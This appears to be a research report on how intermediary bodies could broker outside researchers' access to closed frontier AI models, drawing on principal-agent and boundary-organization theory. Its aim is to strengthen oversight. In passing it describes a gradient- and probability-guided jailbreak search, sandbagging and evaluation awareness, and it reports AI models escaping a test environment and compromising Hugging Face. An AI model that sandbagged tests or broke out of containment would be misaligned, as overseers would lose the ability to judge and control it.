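# Designing intermediary institutions for external researcher access to frontier AI models

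## What outside researchers need from frontier models, and why labs hesitate

An intermediary institution for AI research access stands between a company that develops frontier AI models and outside researchers who want to examine them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep most of theirs closed. Customers can send prompts to a closed model and receive answers, but the lab keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds), the training data and most internal test results.

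The company that sells a closed model also holds the evidence about its safety. A lab may report that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but readers cannot repeat the tests or see which tests the lab left out. Outside researchers could check such claims if they had some of what the lab withholds. An intermediary is any organization between labs and outside researchers that helps decide who gets access, supplies it, protects it or reports on it.

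### Depths of access

Software testers classify access by how much of a system the tester can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to AI. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access covers the whole system, so the researcher can read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an answer.

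Each deeper level of access makes new work possible. Black-box access before release lets a researcher test whether a version without refusal training can help with a cyberattack. A researcher who has to wait for the commercial product must test it with guardrails, which can hide what the model is able to do. Grey-box access permits a guided search for jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The researcher alters a prompt slightly, checks whether the probability of a forbidden answer has risen, keeps the change if it has, and repeats. With outputs alone, the researcher would mostly see refusals and couldn't tell which changes had helped. White-box access supplies gradients, which show in a single calculation how changes to each part of the input would raise or lower that probability, so the search no longer depends on trial and error.

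*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum that an auditor needs. It lists several advantages, including that the same test still works after a lab changes its model's architecture and that an auditor can query a system repeatedly. Black-box access may also be enough for some questions. According to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications policy agency NTIA, a researcher may need only inputs and outputs to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully. Casper and colleagues object that nobody can test every possible input, so evaluators mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Outputs also don't show whether the model declined a harmful request or a separate filter caught it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box results are faithful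 to behavior in practice, but this looks doubtful if a model can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished model.

A lab can give researchers deeper access without handing over its model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run whatever analysis they like through an interface but cannot copy the weights. By their count, it otherwise permits every technique that full white-box access does. This is a form of structured access, a term that *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) takes from the researcher Toby Shevlane, who defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to prevent harmful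 use and to stop the user from getting around the limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

### Model access, information and time

Besides deep enough access to the model, an evaluator needs information about it and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate dimensions. It divides the information into training data, the configuration in which the lab deploys the model, internal evaluations, and safety measures. Labs can share very little of this information. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which offers some reassurance but gives an outsider nothing to inspect.

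Time has often been the scarcest of the three. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In that time, evaluators can run their existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. If they have longer, though, the lab may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

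The dimensions interact. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with token probabilities can write the answer down and multiply the probability of each token given those before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

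That takes one pass through the model, though it works only for an answer the evaluator can specify in advance. Deeper access can thus make up for some lost testing time, but it can't always make up for missing information. Nor can more information always make up for limited access. Even someone with the full training dataset may find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger, from the model's outputs.

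From these dimensions Charnock and colleagues built three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; versions from different points in training; versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; filter responses | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning toward an objective the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
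| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt; the lab's assertions about its own tests; details of safeguards | Tool configurations; sampling settings; detailed evaluation methods | Breakdown of datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

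The last row is the paper's own reading of the Code, and the paper concedes that others may read it differently. On that reading, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not get even AL1. The paper still judges that labs can provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle those that remain. AL3 was untried as of January 2026, as no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

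Researchers also define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. A lab's promise of "grey-box access" therefore means little unless the lab lists the operations it will allow.

By September 2026, practice had changed less than the proposals had. Most third-party evaluations still tested a version of the model through an interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research argues that such tests, when run shortly before release, miss risks that arise while the lab uses the model internally and risks that depend on the lab's own monitoring and procedures. Labs have begun to respond with embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded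 assessments* named four organizations in November 2026, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### What researchers said they needed

Evaluators are only some of the people who want access. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager tried to find out what access safety researchers in general use and what they lack. They collected the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, added papers that cited those, and filtered for relevance. They coded the remaining 66 papers by research area, model and form of access, and interviewed 12 researchers.

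The models that researchers studied varied by employer. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied only models that the researchers or their organization had built, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the other academic papers relied on open-source models and five on a commercial API, an interface through which software can query a model. Only six papers in the whole sample relied on an API alone. Five of those were evaluations, and none were about alignment (making models act as their users want) or interpretability (studying a model's inner workings).

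A sample that starts from the labs' own publications will overstate the share of insiders. It also omits studies that nobody could carry out, and the interviews help fill that gap. Of the twelve interviewees, seven academics said that access often decided which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one example from the report, a researcher attributed a model's odd behavior to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. Seven interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in the largest models, and academics could not study these abilities properly on the open models of the day.

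Needs varied widely by field. Evaluators could do much with plain sampling, alignment researchers needed fine-tuning, and interpretability researchers wanted to inspect and alter nearly everything. Bucknall and Trager recommended that labs build a "research API" with five features:

- more information about each model
- token scores and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions, so that others can repeat a study after a newer model appears
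- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

They left out inspecting model internals because they considered it too sensitive and useful mainly for immature methods. That compromise was reasonable in 2023, when interviewees thought interpretability tools could not yet handle the largest models, but it looks weaker now. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues cites work suggesting that activations may help reveal sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.

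### What labs fear and what they gain

Labs' most concrete worry is the loss of secrets. Token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. With comprehensive access to activations, an outsider can approximately reconstruct the weights, and Bucknall and Trager thought this would not be especially difficult. Competitors can use even ordinary outputs to train a cheaper model that imitates them. An evaluator who works for several labs may also unintentionally take know-how from one to the next.

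Labs also worry about misuse. A model version without refusal training would help a malicious evaluator as readily as an honest one, and notes on how to bypass a safeguard are dangerous if they leak. Providing access also takes time from lab staff, who have to negotiate terms, set up secure access and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

Safeguards do less to relieve labs' fear of bad publicity than their other fears. An evaluator might find that a monitoring system failed after the lab had publicly vouched for it. Confidentiality agreements offer only partial protection. Charnock and colleagues note in the September paper that a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They add that voluntary scrutiny can expose the labs that accept it while shielding those that refuse. Technical and contractual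 safeguards can reduce the risk of theft and misuse, and standard contracts can save staff time. But of embarrassing findings, Charnock and colleagues write that "these are risks that developers will have to incur". The public would have little reason to believe a favorable result from an evaluation that could never embarrass the lab.

The labs' own reasons for granting access appear in a 2025 report on third-party assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. The report describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a lab's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can test the robustness of a safety claim with their own methods, which may expose assumptions that internal teams share. And they can supply expertise that the lab's staff lack, in biosecurity for instance. The report adds that replication turns up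 errors in the original tests and that agreement between independent parties makes a safety claim easier to believe.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, and details of known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for more. Finding a weakness late can do serious damage. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

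The Forum's report is a good guide to what labs will accept voluntarily, which is narrower than what researchers ask for. It does not cover broader auditing or compliance with regulation, and it lets sufficiently independent internal staff carry out some of the "open-ended" assessments. Under its approach, assessors should receive only "the minimum information necessary", and developers engage them when, and as deeply as, the developers expect to be most informative. Bucknall and Trager also favor minimum access, so the dispute is over who decides what is necessary. That decision matters because it limits what an outsider can find.

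### Where an intermediary fits

At present the lab usually makes that judgment. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed six developers and called them gatekeepers, free to favor research that suits their priorities or threatens them less commercially. In one case from the report, Anthropic offered model access to ten researchers through a US government pilot program for climate-related projects, but excluded evaluations of its model Claude.

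An intermediary would take over some of this gatekeeping. Its role differs from that of an evaluator, who tests the model, or an auditor, who checks a lab against a stated standard. These terms are used loosely, and Casper and colleagues call almost any structured evaluation an audit. The EU Code calls for its signatories to use independent external evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. A regulator can enforce such duties, as the EU's AI Office does for the AI Act. An intermediary as such has no power to punish and need not test anything.

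One body may play several of these roles. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates models, and Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that it could also manage access for others. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator also acts as an intermediary by vetting researchers who apply for data from large online platforms. Combining roles makes sense where experts are few, but it creates conflicts of interest. An institute that needs a lab's goodwill for its own early access has a reason not to press that lab on behalf of other researchers, and in 2024 the UK institute was already struggling to get models before release.

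Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independently mediated program of structured access. The mediator would select and vet researchers, before and after a model's release, and distribute subsidized API access. It would also authorize the use of models, data and documents through a research API or another controlled environment. A public body or an industry-funded organization could host the program.

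The harder choice is whether the mediator can overrule a lab. Harrington and Vermeulen took a voluntary version from Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford. In it, a board with members from academia, industry, civil society and affected groups reviews proposals and makes recommendations, which the developer may reject. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that this would suffice, because some labs were reluctant to work even with the British institute, and looked to the Digital Services Act for a stronger model. Under the Act, a platform can refuse a request only if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information. An AI equivalent would need legislation and a regulator, with an independent body to advise on the scientific merit of each application. They left the rules on confidentiality, publication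 and the length of access to a consultation among the parties.

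## How one organization can answer to two principals

An intermediary has to keep both labs and researchers willing to deal with it, even if it can overrule a lab. Public bodies have held a similar position between governments and scientists for decades, and the scholars who study them took their main tool from economics.

### Delegation and hidden information

Principal-agent theory is about delegation. A principal lacks some of the resources it needs to achieve its goal (it may have money but not the necessary skill, for instance), so it pays an agent to do the job. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, explain why this can go wrong even though both sides gain from the exchange. The agent usually knows more than the principal about its own abilities and effort, and it can exploit that advantage.

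Adverse selection arises before the deal, when hidden information about the candidates keeps the principal from choosing the best one. Moral hazard arises afterward, when the principal cannot see how the agent behaves and so cannot tell whether it is doing its best. Both terms come from insurance, and Guston's *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000) gives the standard examples. Health insurance is prone to adverse selection because the people most eager to buy it tend to be those most likely to need it, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Fire insurance creates moral hazard because it gives an owner a reason to burn the building down. Insurers respond with monitoring, such as medical examinations and fire investigations, and with incentives, such as lower premiums for non-smokers and credits for sprinklers.

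Neither the lab nor the researchers could fully check the competence and conduct of an intermediary for AI access. A lab cannot easily judge whether the intermediary is good at spotting careless or dishonest applicants, and later it cannot watch the intermediary enforce every rule. Researchers cannot see whether the intermediary pressed the lab for a version without safety filters or accepted the first refusal. Braun and Guston point out that a principal may also fail to deliver the resources it agreed to, a possibility the literature often ignores. For example, a lab might promise four weeks of testing and give one. The standard theory also assumes that the agent is better informed than the principal, but a lab knows far more about its own model than any intermediary does, so the intermediary has to monitor the lab as well as serve it.

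For decades after the Second World War, the US government funded basic research on the assumption that scientists would police themselves and that useful products would follow automatically. Guston says this assumption collapsed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when congressional committees began to examine cases of scientific misconduct. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, told them that scientists managed the problem in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Informal policing proved inadequate, and the National Institutes of Health set up what became the Office of Research Integrity. The office oversaw universities' investigations and for some years could run its own. In Guston's account, it served both politicians and scientists, because it reassured politicians that researchers were behaving ethically and kept them from meddling directly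 in research.

Braun and Guston also summarize a game that the policy scholar van der Meulen analyzed in 1998. A policy-maker chooses whether to trust or to monitor, and a scientist chooses whether to comply. If the policy-maker trusts, the scientist can gain by slacking. The policy-maker then starts to monitor, the scientist complies, monitoring seems like a waste of money, and the policy-maker goes back to trusting. No pair of choices is stable, because one side always has a reason to change. The two can settle into cooperation if they expect a long relationship, but an access program that a lab sets up for a single model release doesn't offer one. Van der Meulen found four things that help them cooperate: a funding agency that balances their interests, peer review that both find useful, agreement on goals, and competition among agents.

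An organization that answers to two principals can still be captured by one of them. Research councils, the agencies that pass government money to scientists, depend on both politicians and scientists. If a council favors scientists, politicians tighten their control, and if politicians force it to obey, scientists change how they cooperate with it. After the war, scientists' interests seemed to have captured the councils, but by 2003 Braun and Guston thought that political interests were increasingly capturing them. In their view, either kind of capture destabilizes the arrangement and leads the councils to seek a new balance.

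### Accountability in two directions

On the usual view, a second principal makes an agent harder to control. Braun and Guston describe it as a configuration that favors agents, presumably because an agent with two masters can play one off against the other. Guston's own work on boundary organizations makes a more hopeful case: two principals with opposed interests can hold an agent steady. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set out his three criteria for such a body:

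- It gives both sides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use joint outputs ("boundary objects") and standardized packages.
- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate.
- It exists at the frontier between two different social worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

A patent is one of Guston's examples of a joint output. A scientist can use it to establish priority or earn money, while a politician can count it as evidence that research is productive. A standardized package also changes how both sides work. Guston's example is a model agreement that encourages government scientists and private firms to do joint research more often. A standard access contract between labs and universities would work similarly.

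US agricultural extension, which brings university research to farmers, offers one concrete form of the accountability in the third criterion. In a chapter of the workshop report, David Cash describes the county educators who do this work on the High Plains, where irrigation is draining a large aquifer. A state college employs the educator. An elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend to the college whom to hire or fire, which gives farmers leverage over someone whom scientists pay. Cash drew on interviews with more than 80 people and a survey of 220 county agents. The report's other cases include the Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the automobile industry jointly fund to study air pollution.

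Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepts that some blurring between science and politics can lead to better policy, but warns that science may become politicized or politics "scientified", meaning that one enterprise unthinkingly copies the norms of the other. A body that answers only to politicians could end up politicizing science, and one that answers only to scientists could end up scientifying politics. A boundary organization answers to both. Each principal relies on it for something, so each has a reason to pull it back when it leans toward the other. Guston argues that answering to opposing outside authorities makes the organization stable, whereas other organizations seek stability by keeping such authorities at a distance. He compares the idea to James Madison's use of competing interests to check power.

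The mechanism depends on conditions that may not hold. Each principal must notice when the body favors the other and be able to correct it. Each principal must also need the body, or it will leave. In AI access, labs and researchers have unequal power to correct the body. A lab can cut off access to the model. Researchers can refuse to take part or say publicly that the program is a sham, which hurts the lab only if customers, governments or the public care what they think.

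### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Guston illustrated his argument with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which analyzed technical policy questions for the US Congress. Other policy analysis organizations had become politicized over time, and scholars attributed OTA's neutrality to its dual accountability. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its reports. A slanted study would have pleased one party but lost OTA the other's support, so it adopted neutrality as a strategy. It negotiated partisan differences separately for each study and produced reports that either party, or any of several committees, could use for its own purposes.

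A new Republican majority abolished the office in 1995. Guston attributes the decision mainly to budget politics and calls OTA a sacrifice to "the agenda of fiscal discipline". If he is right, Congress did not close OTA for taking sides, and the closure does not refute his claim that answering to two parties can keep a body's reports balanced. But Guston also expects a successful boundary organization to withstand outside forces, and OTA did not survive a change of majority.

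One explanation is that OTA's two principals were parties in the same legislature, which funded it, so whichever party held the majority could end the office without the other's consent. The check that each party placed on OTA's reports did not stop either from closing it. Neutrality may even have made OTA easier to cut, since a body that is equally useful to both parties may have no party willing to fight for it. OTA also fits the theory imperfectly, because it stood between two groups of politicians, while Guston's other examples stand between politicians and scientists. He claims only that the logic is similar.

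An AI intermediary that depends on one lab for funding or model access could repeat the history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It could produce balanced reports for years and still close when that lab's priorities change.

### Foundations between firms and programmers

In open-source software, the party with money is often a company. Volunteers and company employees write the code together, and anyone may copy it. Companies want some assurance that a project they rely on will continue and some influence over it, while volunteers fear that a company will take it over. In *Boundary Organizations: Enabling Collaboration among Unexpected Allies* (2008), Siobhán O'Mahony and Beth Bechky studied open-source projects that worked with firms and found that nonprofit foundations let the two sides cooperate where their interests met without having to agree on everything else. The foundations'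 decisive features concerned governance, membership, ownership, and control over production (writing the code).

The rules of existing foundations show what such features look like. *Growing Open Source Projects with a Stable Foundation* describes the principles of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many projects. Under these principles, a neutral organization holds a project's domain names and trademarks, rather than any single person or company, and the community decides how to use them. The principles also separate funding from participation, so funding a project does not by itself give a company a say in the code.

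Membership rules can limit companies' influence too. According to the Open Source Initiative's *FLOSS Foundations Board and Membership Selections*, only individuals can be members of the Apache Software Foundation. Existing members admit new ones based on their contributions, and the members elect the board. Software in the Public Interest, a foundation affiliated with the Debian project, admits organizations, but each has one vote, the same as an individual. Its board members serve three years, and a third of the seats are up for election each year, so no one can replace the whole board at a single election.

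Foundations that companies join as paying members separate governance from control over production. *forms of open source government* (2026) describes a common structure in which company dues pay for staff, while a technical committee delegates decisions about the code to its maintainers. Apache gives every project the same ladder of roles and the same voting procedures. Apache projects can continue after any one maintainer loses interest, but decisions are slow.

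An AI intermediary could copy the membership and voting rules almost unchanged, but ownership is harder to copy. If an open-source community falls out with a company, it can copy the code and carry on alone, but researchers can't do this with a lab's closed model, and no lab is likely to hand its weights to a neutral foundation. An intermediary could still own the test sets, the software for running them and the archive of past reports, and would keep them if a lab left.

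*The Mutual Shaping of Boundaries and Boundary Organizations* follows a closer match for an AI lab over eight years, a company that set up the intermediary itself and owned the thing in dispute. The company, which runs the online game EVE Online, created a formal body to mediate between itself and the players. Each time the body worked, it changed relations between the company and the players, so the body had to change too. The study describes this process as an unstable chain reaction with unintended consequences. Its course varied with where players took their complaints, how broadly the body represented them, and how information was shared. The case suggests that an AI intermediary should expect to renegotiate its rules, because its original charter may no longer fit after a few years.

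### Agricultural research among unequal parties

Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, tested the theory in a case where the parties were much less equal. "Boundary work" is their term for how researchers manage relations with those who use their findings or hold other kinds of knowledge. They studied the CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centers, and within it a program called Alternatives to Slash and Burn (ASB). ASB had worked since 1994 at ten sites from the Amazon to Sumatra, looking for ways to raise the incomes of poor farmers in the humid tropics without increasing deforestation.

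Clark and colleagues took from earlier scholarship three attributes that supposedly make boundary work effective. People from all sides help set the agenda and produce the knowledge, governance arrangements make the work accountable to them, and the two sides create joint outputs such as maps, models or reports. Clark and colleagues judged effectiveness by whether users found the results relevant, credible and fair.

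Their evidence included an independent review that Clark led, with visits to several sites and interviews with 74 scientists, farmers, officials and advocates. They also used a self-assessment that Tomich ran, new field work in Indonesia and two workshops. They found six kinds of boundary work and sorted them by what people wanted the knowledge for and whether they saw it as coming from one source or from several that might conflict. The intended use of the knowledge accounts for much of the difference in what a program had to achieve.

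| Use of the knowledge | What users had to accept | Example from ASB | How ASB answered to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | That it was credible | Natural and social scientists built joint models of farming and deforestation | Institutions with a commitment to social science sat on the steering group |
| A decision by one user | That it was also relevant | Scientists advised national governments on land use | Annual planning workshops, informal ties, and scientists whom both sides respected |
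| Negotiation among rivals | That it was also fair | ASB mediated between coffee farmers and forestry officials in Indonesia | Separate dealings with each party, largely in the open |

Two of the three attributes were well supported. Meaningful participation mattered in every case, although who had to take part varied. Every case also had successful joint outputs, closely suited to their settings. For example, a "model" was a computer program when natural and social scientists worked together, but a physical model of the landscape when scientists worked with farmers.

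Formal accountability was much less consistent. Clark and colleagues found almost none where politics was most intense, probably because no institution could have enforced it. In Sumberjaya, an upland area of Sumatra, police had evicted coffee farmers whom officials blamed for damaging the watershed. The government later offered farmers conditional community forest permits, but progress was slow because neither side trusted the other. ASB and a spin-off program first dealt with each side separately, then brought them together in neutral meetings. Their research found that coffee farms and mixed-use trees could meet both the farmers' goals for income and the government's for conservation. The resulting permits legally bound both sides, and an independent analysis four years into the work credited the new system with a significant contribution to sustainable development. The program's success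 depended mostly on the commitment and reputation of a few individuals, and Clark and colleagues were unsure that it could last once those people left.

Two other cases come closer to Guston's design. ASB wrote the chapter on tropical forests for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study that the UN secretary-general launched in 2001, and two boards had to approve it. ASB's own steering group protected its scientists' findings from distortion. The Assessment's board, which included conservation and development organizations, guarded against bias toward either cause. In its dealings with national governments, ASB needed permission to operate, but it could leave with its funding if a government would not cooperate. Each side could therefore hurt the other by ending the relationship.

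Clark and colleagues raise two doubts about the earlier literature. Most of its evidence came from single local or national cases in a few European and North American countries, yet reformers were applying its conclusions to research systems in the developing world. Scholars also agreed much more on the attributes of good boundary work than on how to produce them in a particular place. Clark and colleagues conclude that the designs in that literature are probably adequate when the parties have roughly equal power, or democratic access to it. When power is very unequal, the intermediary has to manage the inequality openly. Labs and university researchers are closer to the unequal case, because the lab owns the model being studied and can withdraw it.

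### The missing failures

Critics of this literature object that it over-samples success. Scholars seldom write case studies of bodies that collapse early, so they mostly describe the survivors and list what those have in common. That method can mislead. If most of the collapsed bodies also had board members from both sides, such boards do not explain why the others lasted. The CGIAR study has this weakness. Clark and colleagues chose a program that had won the network's science award, and several of them had worked in it or for its parent organization.

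Evidence about failures is hard to obtain. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues, 2018) reports that research organizations seldom evaluate such initiatives and rarely publish the results when they do. The paper itself evaluates one project at Stockholm University, where two of its four authors worked. Researchers who study a single case often assume from the start that it is a boundary organization. *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization*, for example, applies Guston's three criteria to California's Ocean Science Trust, using 28 interviews with its staff and the people who dealt with it. Such a study can show that a body fits the definition, but not that fitting it made the body succeed.

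In Guston's defense, he called the 1999 workshop behind the report a "plausibility probe", not a formal test. Jensen-Ryan and German (2019) offer a fuller reply in *Environmental science and policy*, which compares 39 published case studies to find out which features and strategies influenced whether environmental science affected political outcomes. With that many cases, a reader can at least ask whether a feature common among the successes is missing where science went unused. The comparison is still subject to any bias in which cases were published.

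The literature also includes captured research councils, the closure of OTA and the unstable body at EVE Online. These less encouraging cases support a weaker conclusion than the one Guston hoped for. Two-sided accountability appears to help keep a body's work acceptable to both sides, but there is little evidence that it keeps the body from closing. A better test would need a list of every such body ever set up, including the ones that closed. AI access programs are still few and recent enough for someone to compile such a list from the start.

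### An illustrative bargain

A small model can show when two principals have any reason to stay. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real lab. Let *s* be the share of findings that researchers may publish, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The lab takes part if

f + vs − hs² − k ≥ 0

and the researchers take part if

ws − c ≥ 0

Here *f* is the lab's private benefit from learning about faults it can fix, *v* is the value of the credibility from publication, *h* is the harm from disclosure, and *k* is the cost of hosting the researchers. For the researchers, *w* is the value of publishing and *c* is the cost of doing the work. Squaring *s* makes the harm grow faster than the share, as it would if findings came out in order from least to most damaging.

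Suppose f = 1, v = 4, h = 5, k = 1, w = 10 and c = 5. The lab's benefit from fixes equals its hosting cost, so the lab stays if 4*s* − 5*s*² ≥ 0, which means *s* can be at most 0.8. The researchers stay if 10*s* − 5 ≥ 0, which means *s* must be at least 0.5. Any share from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore keeps both.

If the harm from disclosure doubles to *h* = 10, perhaps because a court has ruled that plaintiffs can use such reports, the lab's limit falls to 0.4 and no share satisfies both sides. Among other remedies, the intermediary could make hosting cheaper with a standard contract or a shared secure facility. If *k* drops from 1 to 0.2, the lab's limit rises to about 0.55 and a narrow deal becomes possible again.

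| Case | Lab stays up to | Researchers stay from | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Harm doubles (h = 10) | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| Harm doubles, cheaper hosting (k = 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.50 | Yes, barely |
| Harm doubles, cheaper research (c = 3) | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Harm doubles, more valuable credibility (v = 6) | 0.60 | 0.50 | Yes |

With the starting values, every increase in *s* between 0.5 and 0.8 helps the researchers and hurts the lab. An intermediary captured by one side would push the share toward that side's end of the range, where the other side barely breaks even. At 0.8, any rise in *h* would make the lab withdraw. In this model, an intermediary that keeps *s* near the middle can withstand some increase in either *h* or *c*. At 0.65, the lab would tolerate a rise in *h* from 5 to about 6.1, and the researchers would tolerate a rise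 in *c* from 5 to 6.5.

The bargain can also fail after the research is finished. By then the lab has paid for hosting and knows which faults to fix, so it weighs only credibility against harm, or 4s − 5s². This is largest at s = 0.4, so a lab that had agreed to 0.65 would gain by breaking the agreement. Researchers who had already done the work might accept 0.4 rather than publish nothing. But researchers who foresaw this would never begin, because publishing 40 percent of their findings would bring them 4 and the work costs them 5. An intermediary that can hold the lab to the agreed share therefore benefits the lab too, since without a believable promise the lab gets no research.

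The model leaves out much of what makes real negotiations hard. It treats all findings as equally important, but a lab could allow 80 percent of them to be published and withhold the most important 20 percent. Nobody knows in advance what the researchers will find, so *h* is a guess, and the lab may have reason to exaggerate it. Credibility probably depends on who chooses the published findings as well as how many there are, since readers will discount the lab's own selection. The model also omits the intermediary's own interests, any advantage rival labs might gain by refusing scrutiny, and laws that could compel participation.

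Neither inequality includes the people a faulty model might harm. The lab and the researchers could both be satisfied with a share of 0.5 even if the unpublished half contained a warning the public needed.

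## Who pays and who appoints the board

That model left out the intermediary's own interests, starting with its need for funding. An institute that depends on one sponsor for money has a reason to please that sponsor, even if its charter promises independence. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston is a well-documented attempt to design an institute that avoids this problem. Since 1980 it has studied the health effects of air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry, which the EPA regulates.

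### Half the money from each side

In the late 1970s the EPA and the carmakers were fighting over emissions limits, and neither trusted the other's science. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that endangered public health, and required manufacturers to prove that their products did not. Terry Keating, in his case study of HEI for the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, points out that this burdened the industry heavily without making its research more credible to the EPA. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicles, thought an independent institute would serve both sides better. They persuaded the heads of the major car companies to support the idea.

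Each side paid about $3 million a year. By 2000, the industry's half came from 28 makers and sellers of vehicles and engines, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). If they paid equally, each supplied less than 2 percent of the budget, so losing any one company would have done little damage.

One drawback of the equal split was that the founding agreement made no provision for increases, so the budget stayed near $6 million for two decades while American consumer prices roughly doubled. Strict matching also magnifies any cut. If each sponsor pays only what the other pays, the institute loses two dollars for every dollar one sponsor withholds.

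The sponsors have less power over HEI's people than over its money. They approve appointments to the board, which then appoints the scientific committees and manages the staff without them. Greenbaum (2012), HEI's president at the time, told Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* that the EPA's administrator and the industry must both agree to each board member, and that no member may be a current employee of a sponsor. Either side can therefore block a director it distrusts. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired HEI's first board, whose members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs.

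Two separate committees do the scientific work. The Research Committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, draws up a program, invites applications and recommends investigators to the board. HEI's contracts with the chosen investigators let it shape a study's scope, audit the data during the study and obtain the underlying data. Investigators must report all their findings, including those that show no effect. The Review Committee then evaluates the finished study. Its members had no part in choosing or supervising the study, so they have no stake in its looking good. They commission outside reviews and write a critique, which HEI publishes with the investigators' report.

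HEI doesn't take policy positions. It may publish evidence that a pollutant raises death rates, but it won't say how much of the pollutant the law should allow. A recommendation would put HEI on one side of the dispute that divides its sponsors. The rule also leaves the interpretation of its findings to any group that can publicize its own reading.

The main criticism of the design is that it was slow. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that HEI's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It advised HEI to find sponsors outside the car industry, improve relations with its existing ones, and relax its insistence on balanced funding. Powers later conceded that HEI had taken a long time to learn that environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also had a claim on it. HEI responded by widening its board, sponsorship and mission, and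 began to reanalyze other people's data.

Much of this account comes from people close to the institute. Powers co-founded it and Greenbaum ran it. Keating was working at the EPA when he presented his case study, and according to the EPA he later managed the agency's dealings with HEI. HEI faced a better test in 1997, when it took on a job that powerful people on both sides were watching.

### A demand for confidential data

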